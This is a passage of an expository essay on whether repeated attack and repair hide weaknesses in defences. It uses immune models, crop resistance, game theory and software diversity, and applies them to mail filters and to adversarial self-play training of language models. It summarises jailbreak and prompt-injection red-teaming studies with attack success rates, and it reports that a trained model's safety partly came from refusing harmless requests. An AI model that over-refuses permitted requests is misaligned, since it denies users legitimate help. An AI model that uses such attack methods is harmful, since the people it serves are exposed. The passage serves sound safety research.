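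If the germs cannot mutate, the T-cells clear a small dose in about a week. With mutation added and everything else unchanged, a few mutants escape the first response and the infection becomes chronic. It then goes through these stages:

1. The T-cells hold the germs at a low, almost constant number, while the germs drift along the line away from the shapes that the T-cells attack best.
2. The limit on T-cells narrows the range of shapes they cover, so germs survive on both sides of that range. The T-cells clear the germs in the middle, which leaves two strains that move apart.
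3. For several hundred days a single group of T-cells controls both strains. Eventually the strains are so far apart that the T-cells split into two groups as well, and their total number roughly doubles.
4. The higher total speeds up the decline of T-cells everywhere else on the line, and the germs go on splitting into new strains.
5. Around day 870 the T-cells lose control, and the germs multiply until they reach the limit of what the body can support.

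For most of this time the defence appears to work. The number of germs rises briefly whenever a strain splits, but the T-cells bring it down again. Counting only the germs would give little warning of the collapse, because the damage is the shrinking reserve of T-cells for other shapes.

In the model, a germ that mutates faster does not always do better. Within a narrow range of mutation rates, enough mutants survive the first immune response to provoke a second one that clears them all. The speed of the collapse also depends on how strongly the body enforces its limit on T-cells. Schlesinger and colleagues chose a strong limit for their main example. Under a weaker one, the splitting and escape take thousands of days instead of hundreds.

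This model is also simpler than any real infection, because each germ has a single target for the T-cells and germs of every shape reproduce equally well. Schlesinger and colleagues note that the sudden loss of control after a long chronic phase resembles the onset of AIDS, but they did not fit the model to patients' records. They mention a competing view, that other immune defences or a shortage of resources control most chronic infections while the T-cells become unresponsive.

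Both models produce this kind of fragility only when capacity is fixed. A mail filter that stores each known fraud as a separate rule can add rules without deleting old ones, so it has no obvious counterpart to the lost naive cells. In a fraud department with ten investigators, the counterpart is lost time, because investigators who specialize in last year's scheme have less time to look at anything unfamiliar.

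### Decay behind a shield

A new layer of protection can also weaken the layers it protects. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank calls this the paradox of robustness. Frank (2023) argues in *Robustness and complexity* that the better a system guards against the failure of its parts, the more those parts tend to decay. His thought experiment starts with the body's several defences against cancer, such as brakes on cell division and a program that makes damaged cells kill themselves. If evolution added another defence, a fault in an old one would do less harm, so natural selection would remove such faults less effectively. After many generations the old defences would be weaker, and the body could no longer safely lose the new one.

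Frank's clearest example comes from computer storage. Engineers used to protect data by building expensive, reliable disk drives. They later moved to arrays of cheap drives that hold overlapping copies of the data, so the data survives when a drive fails. Suppose a good drive has a 1% chance of failing in a given period and a cheap one has a 5% chance. If two cheap drives hold the same data and fail independently, the chance of losing it is only 0.25%, lower than with one good drive. But if the second copy were then removed, the risk would rise to 5%, five times that of the good drive.

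The mathematics is in Frank (2007), in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*. A receptor on a cell must respond to the right molecule and ignore wrong ones. Wrong molecules fall off sooner, so the receptor can screen them out by waiting before it sends a signal. Let δ stand for how well the receptor itself tells the molecules apart and τ for the length of the wait. If equal numbers of right and wrong molecules attach, the ratio of correct to false signals is

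$$e^{\delta\tau}$$

A receptor with δ = 2 and τ = 1 sends about 7.4 correct signals for each false one. So does a receptor with δ = 1 and τ = 2, because the longer wait makes up for its poorer discrimination. If the wait goes back to 1, the second receptor's ratio drops to 2.7. Anyone who checked only this ratio during the longer wait would see no difference between the receptors, although the second sends fewer signals of both kinds.

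Waiting loses some right molecules, which also fall off before the signal, and good discrimination takes resources. Frank let both traits evolve as false signals became more harmful, then repeated the calculation with the wait fixed. The receptor's own discrimination ended up lower when the wait could lengthen, even though the organism as a whole did better. He thinks most of this decline comes from selection for parts that take fewer resources, and a smaller share from harmful mutations that selection no longer removes.

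Frank admits that compelling biological examples are hard to find, because researchers would need to trace when a protection appeared and then how the parts behind it declined. The protein Hsp90, which helps other proteins fold, is a partial example. With Hsp90 present, some variations in those proteins do no harm and can accumulate, and removing Hsp90 may then expose them. The disk drives are a clearer example, but their decline was never hidden. Engineers chose the cheap drives deliberately and could go back to better ones.

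Plant breeders can lose a crop's general resistance to a disease without noticing. The plant pathologist J. E. Vanderplank described this in a 1963 book and called it the Vertifolia effect, after a potato variety. Vertifolia had strong genes against late blight, the disease that caused the Irish potato famine. When the blight evolved to overcome those genes, Vertifolia had less general resistance left than varieties with fewer such genes.

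Breeders can lose general resistance to blight without noticing, because a major resistance gene, or R gene, can hide differences in it. An R gene stops certain strains of blight almost completely. General resistance comes from many genes with small effects and slows all strains. Where an R gene keeps every plant in a breeder's field healthy, plants with good and poor general resistance look the same. The breeder chooses among them for other qualities, such as yield, and general resistance can disappear over several rounds of selection.

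Colon, Turkensteen and colleagues support the first half of this explanation in *Durable resistance to late blight (Phytophthora infestans) in old potato cultivars*. They write that R genes mask or imitate general resistance in many breeding stocks. To avoid this, they grew 22 varieties without R genes, introduced between 1900 and 1954, and exposed them for three seasons to blight that can overcome most known R genes. The results closely matched resistance ratings from 1929 to 1954, which suggests that general resistance can last for decades.

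Colon and colleagues did not test whether breeding behind R genes causes general resistance to decline. They mention another possible reason for the weakness of modern potatoes. Breeders lost interest in resistance when effective fungicides arrived, and many recent varieties are very susceptible. In that case, fungicides rather than R genes would have masked the loss of resistance. Breeding for yield can reduce resistance even when nothing masks the loss. In British wheat, the gene that most increases susceptibility to a leaf disease called Septoria lies very close to one that increases yield, so breeders who selected for yield tended to get both. Many breeders have reported the Vertifolia effect, but it is hard to document and does not occur in every case.

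A strong protection can also fail without any underlying decay. AHDB, the British farming body that publishes a list of recommended wheats, reports in *Major winter wheat yellow rust resistance gene fails* that yellow rust infected several varieties its 2025/26 list classed as resistant when young. The fungus had overcome a gene called Yr15. *Toward combining qualitative race-specific and quantitative race-nonspecific disease resistance by genomic selection* gives an earlier example, in which a strain of stem rust overcame a widely planted wheat gene and caused severe epidemics in eastern Africa in 2004. Neither case shows what had happened to the plants' general resistance. According to Farmers Weekly's *Yellow rust resistance blamed on dominant wheat varieties*, the British ratings are based on field observations because breeders do not always disclose the genes involved, so a high rating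 may come from one gene or many.

Losing general resistance can also make an R gene fail sooner. *Quantitative resistance increases the durability of qualitative resistance to Leptosphaeria maculans* tested this in oilseed rape over five years. The researchers put the same R gene into two varieties with different levels of general resistance. Each year they infected each variety with crop remains from its own plots the year before, so the fungus had time to adapt to it. According to the summary in *Status and advances in mining for blackleg (Leptosphaeria maculans) quantitative resistance (QR)*, plants with both the R gene and strong general resistance had less disease than those without the general resistance until the fifth year. *Farther, slower, stronger* (Quenouille, Montarry and colleagues, 2012) reports that studies of three combinations of plant and disease have found the same advantage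 when R genes are combined with general resistance.

### Evidence that resistance can be cheap

Specialization occurs only if resisting one threat uses up something the organism needs elsewhere. Biologists have looked for such a tradeoff in some animals and found almost none. Labbé, Vale and Little (2010), in *Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna*, studied a water flea and a bacterium that sterilizes and eventually kills it. They compared fleas that had fought off the bacterium with fleas that had never met it, so any harm from fighting it off should appear as a difference between the two groups.

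In Labbé and colleagues' first experiment, with four genetic lines of fleas, resisting clearly harmed only one line, and only at a high dose of the more infectious strain. Those fleas died younger and had fewer offspring. A second experiment exposed fleas once, twice or four times, and a third exposed them at three temperatures, one of them stressful. Neither showed harm from resisting. The team also reanalysed two older sets of data, in which fleas that resisted higher doses died sooner. Across the five experiments, resisting was harmful only under some conditions, mostly at high doses.

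Results differ in other species. Labbé and colleagues surveyed earlier work, mostly on insects, and found that 12 of 22 studies detected a disadvantage to being resistant even when no parasite was present. Eight of nine found that fighting off a parasite harmed the host. They suspect that journals favour studies that find such disadvantages, and note that many experiments used harsh conditions or parasites that the animals would not meet in nature. They also cite freshwater snails that were still resistant to a parasite more than 100 years after people had moved them out of its range. If resistance had been a large disadvantage, snails without it should have replaced them by then.

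Co-evolution may even reduce the harm that resistance does to the host. In another study that Labbé and colleagues describe, a freshwater crustacean was worse off for responding to a parasite that was new to its population, while populations that had evolved alongside the parasite seemed to suffer no such harm. Attackers can also adapt without becoming worse off. *Adaptation to resistant hosts increases fitness on susceptible hosts* describes potato worms that overcame a plant's resistance within eight generations of living on it and also did better on ordinary potatoes.

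This evidence weakens the idea that every gain in resistance causes a loss elsewhere. However, the water fleas' resistance seems to work only against particular strains of the bacterium, so a flea can resist one strain with no measurable loss and still be vulnerable to another. The experiments measured growth, lifespan and offspring, but did not test whether resisting one parasite made the fleas more vulnerable to a different one.

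A changing environment can favour either generalists, which do reasonably well under all conditions, or specialists, which do very well under some and badly under others. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* (McEnany and Good, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on how fast conditions change and how many mutations compete. The paper models a large population of single-celled organisms that reproduce asexually while the environment switches between two states.

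If the environment switches very quickly, a mutation's success depends on its average effect over both states, so specialists get no extra benefit from their good periods. If it switches very slowly, a mutation can take over before conditions change, so any weakness in the other state hardly matters. Between these extremes, earlier models with one mutation at a time often favoured generalists. But McEnany and Good find that when many mutations compete at once, a specialist mutation can be 10 to 100 times as likely to take over the population as a generalist one with the same average effect.

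The advantage comes from timing. A specialist mutation that appears at the start of a good period multiplies quickly, so its descendants have more chances to pick up further helpful mutations before conditions turn. Those mutations keep the lineage competitive during the bad period, and the early lead compounds. For rare specialist mutations and regular switching, McEnany and Good derive an approximate ratio:

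$$\frac{\text{chance that the specialist takes over}}{\text{chance that the generalist takes over}} \approx \frac{e^{\Delta s\,\tau/2}}{\Delta s\,\tau}$$

Here Δ*s* is half the difference between the specialist's effects in the two states, and τ is now the number of generations each state lasts. If Δ*s* is 5% per generation and each state lasts 200 generations, Δ*s*τ is 10 and the specialist is about 15 times as likely to take over. The formula holds only when each state lasts long enough for the difference between the states to matter, and when conditions change many times before a mutation can take over.

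Varied threats therefore do not guarantee a general defence. A short-term advantage can outweigh what a lineage loses later, as it did in the forest simulation when the hares crowded out the tortoises between rare sparks. However, this result comes from a simplified model in which the environment changes independently of the population.

### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Filtering, specialization and decay can all produce a system that passes its usual tests and then fails against something new. They make different predictions about how the current system compares with its original version, and about which changes would help:

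| Mechanism | Current version compared with the original | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | No worse against any attack, and the remaining flaws are in both versions | Search for flaws in a different way |
| Specialization | Better against common attacks, worse against rare or new ones | Add capacity, or reserve some for unfamiliar attacks |
| Decay behind a shield | At least as good while the shield holds, worse than the original without it | Test and improve the other layers with the shield switched off |

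The company can send a new fraud through both the first and current versions of its mail filter to see whether the gap was there from the start, as filtering predicts, or whether retraining opened it. If retraining opened it, the company needs further tests to find out why. Suppose the company has since added a list of blocked senders, which stops most fraud before it reaches the filter, and switches the list off for these tests.

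If the current filter has specialized, it should do better than the old one on common frauds and worse on rare ones, and a larger filter trained on the same messages should lose less on the rare ones. If it has decayed, it should do worse even on the common frauds that the list normally stops, because few of those have reached the filter for training. Training on the blocked messages should help with this decay, but a larger filter would not help much.

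These mechanisms can operate together, and they do not cover every failure a defence can create. Stromberg and Carlson mention autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body it protects. An animal without an immune system could not have that disease, however it divided its resources.

An adaptive attacker also makes comparisons between versions harder to interpret. Suppose testers spend a month writing messages that get past the current filter, then try the same messages on the old one. The old filter will probably stop some of them because nobody wrote them to get past it. Each message it stops reveals a gap that the old filter lacked, but the old filter may have just as many other gaps. To find out whether retraining made the filter more fragile overall, the testers would have to attack each version separately, with equal effort, and compare how often they succeed.

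## The case that wider and continual attack removes the weaknesses

Hidden failures left by repeated attack and repair may be due only to attacks that were too narrow, rather than to a flaw in the method. In that case, the remedy is to attack the system in more ways and to keep doing so. For example, a mail filter that has specialized in recent fraud can train on old, new and invented messages together.

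Using varied methods of attack can also expose flaws that would otherwise go unrepaired. In the earlier example of a system with 100 flaws, four rounds of testing left about 9.6 of the 10 hard ones. Suppose a second team joins from the start, with a method that has a 50% chance of finding each flaw in each round. After four rounds, an average of 0.6 hard flaws remain.

### Why training against the latest attack can go in circles

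Game theory gives this view its most exact form. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors when the winner of each round takes a point from the loser. A defender who trains only against the latest attack answers rock with paper. The attacker switches to scissors, the defender to rock, the attacker to paper and the defender to scissors. The attacker then returns to rock, and the cycle repeats. Each change beats the opponent's last move, but the defender is no harder to beat than at the start.

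In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the mix of everything the opponent has played so far. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with rock and, when two moves are equally good, pick the one they did not just play. After 12 rounds, each has played rock four times, paper five times and scissors three times. An opponent who knew these proportions could win an average of one-twelfth of a point per round. After 102 rounds the counts are 34, 35 and 33, and the opponent could win only about a hundredth of a point per round. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the mixes approach an unexploitable strategy in every finite zero-sum game. But a defender who uses only the latest reply, rather than the mix, remains easy to beat because each reply is a single move.

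The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, reaches the same goal with a short list of moves for each player:

1. Calculate the best mix for each player, using only the moves on the lists.
2. Search the whole game for each player's best response to the other's mix.
3. If a response improves on that player's current result, add it to the list and repeat. Otherwise stop.

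If both lists start with rock, the players add paper and then scissors. The best mix is then one-third of each, no move beats it, and the procedure stops. It must stop in any finite game, because it eventually runs out of moves to add. When it stops, the defender has the smallest possible worst-case loss.

Most games of interest have too many strategies to search exhaustively. Policy-space response oracles, a method Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to find a good response instead of the exact best one. Each trained program joins a population, and the next program trains against a mix of that population's members.

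DeepMind used a related method for AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II. It kept frozen copies of earlier players in a "league". The main players trained against themselves and these copies, and more often against the opponents that beat them. Other players, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the current main players or across the whole league. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. This is good evidence that training against a varied population can produce very strong play. However, beating almost everyone in ordinary matches does not rule out a weakness that some opponent could find, and the result may not carry over to tasks that lack StarCraft's fixed rules and clear winner.

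### What happens when someone adds a move

Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, "well", which beats rock and scissors because both fall in, and loses to paper because paper covers it. Against a defender who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, an attacker who always plays well wins two rounds in three and loses one. The defender loses an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

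of a point per round, with a strategy that no attack could exploit in the original game.

If the defender can also play the move "well", more training solves the problem. That move never does worse than rock, whatever the opponent plays, so the defender drops rock and plays paper, scissors and "well" equally often. This brings the worst-case loss back to zero.

The defender may not have that option, since a new attack doesn't always come with a new defence. With only the three original moves, the defender's best mix is three-ninths rock, four-ninths paper and two-ninths scissors, which still lets the attacker win one-ninth of a point per round. Training has cut the loss by two-thirds, but further training can't reduce it to zero. The guarantee is only that the defender does as well as the available moves allow, which may not be well enough.

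The guarantee also depends on an attacker who can find the best responses. If the training attacker never tries the move "well", training stops at the equal mix of the other three moves, and its records look the same as those from a game without "well". Language models, programs that generate text, face far more possible attacks. A model that reads text in units called tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, could receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token messages. The theorem can still apply because that number is finite, but nobody can search all the messages.

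### Proposals to keep AI systems under attack

Some researchers want continual attack to become a normal part of running an AI system. Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position* that AI safety should aim for antifragility, Nassim Taleb's term for things that improve when exposed to shocks. By their definitions, a robust system withstands a known disturbance, a resilient one recovers from it, and an antifragile one becomes better able to handle the next. They propose controlled exposure to rare events, monitoring for new attacks, and stress tests, all continuing after deployment. They would keep existing safeguards and run the stress tests in simulations or on a small scale, where the system can recover from failure.

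Jin and Lee support this with a model of a decision-maker who has false beliefs about the world. Suppose a developer chooses a plan they believe is worth 10 points, but it is really worth 2. They rate the best plan at 8 points or more, and that rating is off by at most 1. The best plan is then worth at least 7 points, so the developer loses at least 5 by choosing the wrong one. Jin and Lee conclude that disasters of this kind are inevitable in complex systems. But the theorem they rely on shows only that such disasters are possible, since in any setting with at least three states and two steps, someone can construct false beliefs that lead to one.

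They also point out that more training on known data doesn't help if the developer treats the dangerous situation as impossible. This is a good argument for wider testing, but stress tests have the same problem, because a test designed around the same beliefs will leave the situation out. Jin and Lee describe current examples of antifragile behaviour in machine learning as partial, so their paper is mainly a proposal.

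*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes "safe-by-coevolution", in which safety measures and capabilities develop together. Developers start with a system they have verified to be within a safety margin. They upgrade it through simulated attacks and feedback, check that it is still within the margin, and repeat. If it crosses a serious limit, they halt it, redefine the margin and rebuild from a verified checkpoint.

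Sun and colleagues describe this as safety by induction, but the argument is only as strong as the check on each upgrade. If each upgrade had an independent 99% chance of staying within the margin, the chance that all 100 upgrades would stay within it would be about 37%. The plan to halt and rebuild helps only if developers notice the failure in time, which is hard when the failure is hidden.

Their inspiration is the immune system, which has far greater resources than germs and a fast evolutionary process of its own. B-cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, mutate their antibody genes, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to a germ multiply. Germs go through many generations during one human life, while the genes a person inherits stay the same. If we compare only those rates and overlook the body's resources and B-cell evolution, the immune system can seem to prove that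 a defence can hold out against attackers that evolve faster.

The immune system example supports breadth as well as repetition, because the body produces receptors of many random shapes before it meets the germs they fit. It shows that such a defence can work most of the time, but it doesn't rule out hidden failures. In the simulation by Schlesinger and colleagues, the immune system eventually lost control. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also limited because biological systems can tolerate individual failures, while an advanced AI system might cause irreversible harm by failing once.

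### Training attacker and defender language models together

Researchers have started to test the idea by training two language models against each other, one to write attacks and one to resist them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both roles and proved a guarantee for an idealized version of the game. A judge, itself a trained model, scores each response between −1 and 1. A plain refusal scores 0, so the defender can always get at least 0 by refusing. At equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy. No prompt can then bring the defender's score below 0, because the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt. The defender's response to every prompt is therefore safe by the judge's standard.

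This proof assumes that training reaches equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say is hard to achieve exactly. It also does not cover harm that the judge fails to recognize.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use two separate models. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender. They also reject the zero-sum rule, because an attacker who wins whenever the defender loses can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish. Their method, AdvGame, repeats these steps:

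1. Draw a request from a collection in which each one has a label, harmful or harmless.
2. Have the attacker reword the request in two ways, keeping its meaning.
3. Have the defender write two responses to each rewording.
4. Ask a judge model to pick the better response in each pair. For a harmful request, the better response steers the user to safe related information. For a harmless one, it is the more helpful response.
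5. Ask the judge to compare the two rewordings by their winning responses, with the goals swapped. The attacker's better rewording is the one that gets more help with a harmful request, or more evasion of a harmless one. A rewording that changes the meaning loses to one that keeps it.
6. Adjust the attacker to make its winning rewording more likely, and the defender to make its winning responses more likely.
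7. Update a moving average of each model's recent versions. These averaged models write the text in the next round.

For the defender, step 6 reduces the following loss on each pair of responses:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *x* is the reworded request, *y*_w the winning response and *y*_l the losing one. The current defender gives a response the probability π, and the original model gives it π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio of the winning response's probability to the losing one's increases relative to the same ratio under the original model. The constant β, which Paulus and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the defender close to the original.

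They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and then attacked each finished defender with three automated methods that were not part of the training. PAIR and TAP write readable text, while GCG produces unreadable strings and needs access to the model's internals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded:

| Attack | Qwen, original | Qwen, trained | Llama, original | Llama, trained |
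|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 24.4 |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten tries | 55.6 | 11.3 | 34.4 | 9.7 |

The improvement extends to attackers not used in training, even GCG, although AdvGame trains only on readable text. But GCG still succeeds about a quarter of the time. Llama also went from answering 98.8% of harmless requests that look suspicious to answering 69.9%, so part of its safety comes from refusing too much. Qwen fell only from 100% to 94.4%.

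Paulus and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. These are the success rates against Qwen for three fixed collections of attacks:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

An attacker that never improved still produced most of the gain, including 87% of it on WildJailbreak, and co-evolution added the rest. Removing the moving average of the model's parameters did much more damage than removing co-evolution. Paulus and colleagues suggest this may be because a model that learns only from its newest version overfits to recent changes. Fictitious play averages over past moves for a similar reason, although averaging a model's parameters is not the same as keeping a population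 of opponents.

A language model has an advantage over a rock-paper-scissors player because it sees the attack before it responds. In the analysis by Paulus and colleagues, the best response to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker uses it, so one ideal defender could respond well to every prompt without needing to cycle. Real networks can still lose old skills while learning new ones, which Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) call adversarial forgetting in *DACE*. They also describe a corresponding problem with the attacker, which settles on a few successful strategies, so the defender practises against only those.

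Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells, made up of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and give the attacker a bonus for using neglected cells. They also store successful attacks for the defender to face again. For an attack with *s* successes and *f* failures so far, the estimated chance of success is

$$\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

An attack that worked on its only try gets an estimate of 67%, and one that worked on all of ten tries gets 92%. The program reduces both counts every round, since old results are less informative about a defender that has changed. It favours dangerous attacks but sometimes retries uncertain ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer (2026)* also combines self-play with replay of past experience, arguing that a defence trained against a fixed attacker overfits to known attacks.

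In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether training against past opponents helps defend against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material, such as web pages or e-mails, that an AI agent reads while doing a task. A test attacker that adapted its attempts during each task succeeded against the original model 41.3% of the time. Training the defender on fixed attacks reduced this to 31.0%. Training attacker and defender together reduced it to 28.1%, or 25.8% if both also faced past opponents.

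A further stage cut the figure to 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues had the attackers trained in the loop challenge stronger models, and the defender learned from 5,760 demonstrations of tasks completed safely. Co-evolution contributed indirectly, because those attackers helped to produce the demonstrations, but the defender improved far more by copying them than by playing against past opponents.

The largest project of this kind is OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker that trains against a varied population of defender models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that they used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker could change only a limited part of what the defender read, such as one search result, and could try its attacks on the defender only a limited number of times. OpenAI's announcement post, also titled *GPT-Red*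 (2026), reports that the system found successful attacks on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios that were not part of the attacker's training, compared with 13% for human testers. This supports the idea that an automated attacker can find good responses, though not necessarily the best ones.

### Gains inside and outside the training loop

A low success rate against the training attacker can mean that the defender is strong or that the attacker is weak. *MAGIC (2026)*, which trains separate attacker and defender models, acknowledges that how widely its attacker explores depends heavily on the attacker's initial training and capacity. Yu and colleagues tested this attacker after 300 steps of training. It succeeded against its own defender in only 3.8% of requests, but it had also become a poor attacker, averaging 14.3% against four unfamiliar models, compared with 33.5% for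 an untrained attacker. Against the MAGIC defender, the untrained attacker succeeded in 10.5% of requests and the DACE attacker in 16.3%. Yu and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, but the example shows why developers need to test the attacker as well as the defender.

OpenAI's most striking figure also comes from testing a model against GPT-Red, the attacker used to train it. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are attacks that a user types into the conversation. OpenAI also reports six times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark for such attacks than its best model had four months earlier. The benchmark result is better evidence of general improvement, though OpenAI designed and ran the tests. Wallace and colleagues themselves write that robustness remains far from solved.

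Attacks spread over several messages are a harder test for models trained on single messages. In Yu and colleagues' loop, attackers succeeded against the defenders trained alongside them only 1.6% to 3.4% of the time. But the training reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-message attack, against Qwen2.5-7B only from 94.9% to 79.1%. This measure is demanding because it counts a request as a success for the attacker if any of ten strategies works. Counting each strategy separately, the rate fell from 50.7% to 37.5%. Liu and colleagues' training reduced X-Teaming's success rate against the same model from 88% to 80%. Both methods gave some protection against a new kind of attack, but most of the weakness remained.

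To show that wider attack removes weaknesses in general, developers would need to freeze the trained defender and give it to independent attackers who had no part in the training. The attackers would need time to adapt and permission to use methods the developers had not considered. They would also need to attack the original model with equal effort, as with the old and new mail filters, to find out whether training had created new weaknesses.

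## The case for ensembles and other kinds of diversity

Wider attack removes only the weaknesses that some attacker finds during training. An ensemble might also protect against weaknesses that nobody has found.

Suppose the company runs three mail filters that each miss 10% of fraudulent messages, and it blocks any message that at least one of them flags. If their misses are independent, a miss by one filter doesn't change the chance that the others miss the same message. The chance that all three miss it is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The company lets through a hundredth as much fraud as it would with one filter, without building a better filter or knowing what any of them misses.

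This calculation fails if the filters tend to miss the same messages. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several supposedly separate parts fail on the same input or from the same cause. In the extreme case, the three filters are exact copies, so they all miss the same messages and together still miss 10%.

### Why separately built defences fail together

An obvious improvement on copying is to have three teams each build a filter without consulting one another. Engineers call this design diversity. *Modelling software design diversity*, a survey by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), describes its use in Airbus aircraft and railway signalling. Many engineers once assumed that separately written programs would also fail independently.

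Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow. They imagine the whole population of programs that different teams might write for the same job. For an input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that fail on *x*, so it measures how hard the input is. Hiring two separate teams amounts to drawing two programs at random from this population. On any given input the two fail independently, and the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives the chance that both fail on an input drawn at random:

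$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Here *E* is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so on average separately built programs fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

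The difference can be large. Suppose 90% of frauds are easy to detect, and a randomly built filter misses each of these with probability 0.01. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they imitate a real supplier's invoices, and a filter misses each of these with probability 0.91. The average miss rate is still 10%, because 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1. The variance is 0.0729, so two filters both miss 8.3% of frauds instead of 1%. For three filters the figure is

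$$E[\theta^3] = 0.9 \times 0.01^3 + 0.1 \times 0.91^3 \approx 0.075$$

Three filters therefore miss 7.5% of frauds, 75 times the 0.1% that the company expected when it assumed their errors were independent. The company would need 49 filters to reach 0.1%.

The reason is that 91% of the frauds the first filter misses are hard ones. So although the second filter misses only 10% of all frauds, it misses 83% of those that got past the first.

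Even the 7.5% rate holds only if senders keep mixing easy and hard frauds in the same proportions. A sender who uses only hard ones gets past all three filters 75% of the time. Variation in difficulty therefore makes the filters fail together and gives an adaptive adversary a class of inputs to target.

Difficulty doesn't need to vary this much to matter. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program fails on one input in 5,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Suppose designers want a majority vote among programs to be wrong on fewer than one input in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under the model 17 are needed. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the distribution of difficulty because hardly any data existed.

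The same mathematics applies to hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, considers an emergency cooling system that works if either of two similar pumps starts. If 10% of operating conditions prevent every pump of that type from starting and the rest prevent none, the second pump doesn't make the system more reliable.

Keeping teams separate also makes it harder to find mistakes in the specification they share, because people find such mistakes by talking to one another. Every team will build in the mistakes that remain. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 partly because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers.

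### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Designers can do better by making the teams work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by two methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that a program of each kind fails on the same random input is

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

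The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. With a negative covariance, the pair does better than it would if A and B failed independently.

Suppose filter A reads the text of a message, while filter B only checks the bank details against past payments. For each filter, 10% of frauds are still hard to catch, with the same miss rates as before, but no fraud is hard for both. Together they miss 0.19% of frauds, compared with 1% if their misses were independent and 8.3% for two filters built by the same method. A sender who uses only frauds that are hard for A gets through 0.91% of the time, because B catches nearly all of them.

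Mixing methods can help even when the covariance is positive. The product of two numbers never exceeds the average of their squares, so the programs in an AB pair fail together no more often than the average for an AA pair and a BB pair. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, an AB pair may still be less safe than an AA pair if B produces much less reliable programs. But a pair built by two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses can beat a pair built by the best method.

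Showing that a real pair has a negative covariance is much harder. Littlewood and colleagues mention one experiment with software versions that found it, but they call that case contrived and see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) reports a little more encouraging evidence from an experiment in which different procedures for finding software faults did better than they would have if they were independent.

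A negative covariance is also not enough against an adaptive adversary. Suppose the example is changed so that one fraud in 1,000 is hard for both filters, while each filter still finds 10% hard in total. The pair now misses 0.27% of ordinary frauds, still much less than independent filters would miss, and the covariance is still negative. But a sender who discovers the shared hard frauds gets through 83% of the time. A test on 1,000 ordinary frauds would include only about one of them, so this failure mode of the ensemble is hidden even if engineers know each filter's weaknesses well.

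Repairing the versions may also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off between making each version more reliable and keeping the versions diverse. If every version goes through the same tests, the flaws that remain may be ones the versions share.

### How machine-learning ensembles try to obtain diversity

The simplest way to make trained models differ is to give them different data. In bagging, a common technique, each model trains on its own random sample of the same dataset. Designers can also give the models different architectures (arrangements of the network's parts) or different random starting parameters.

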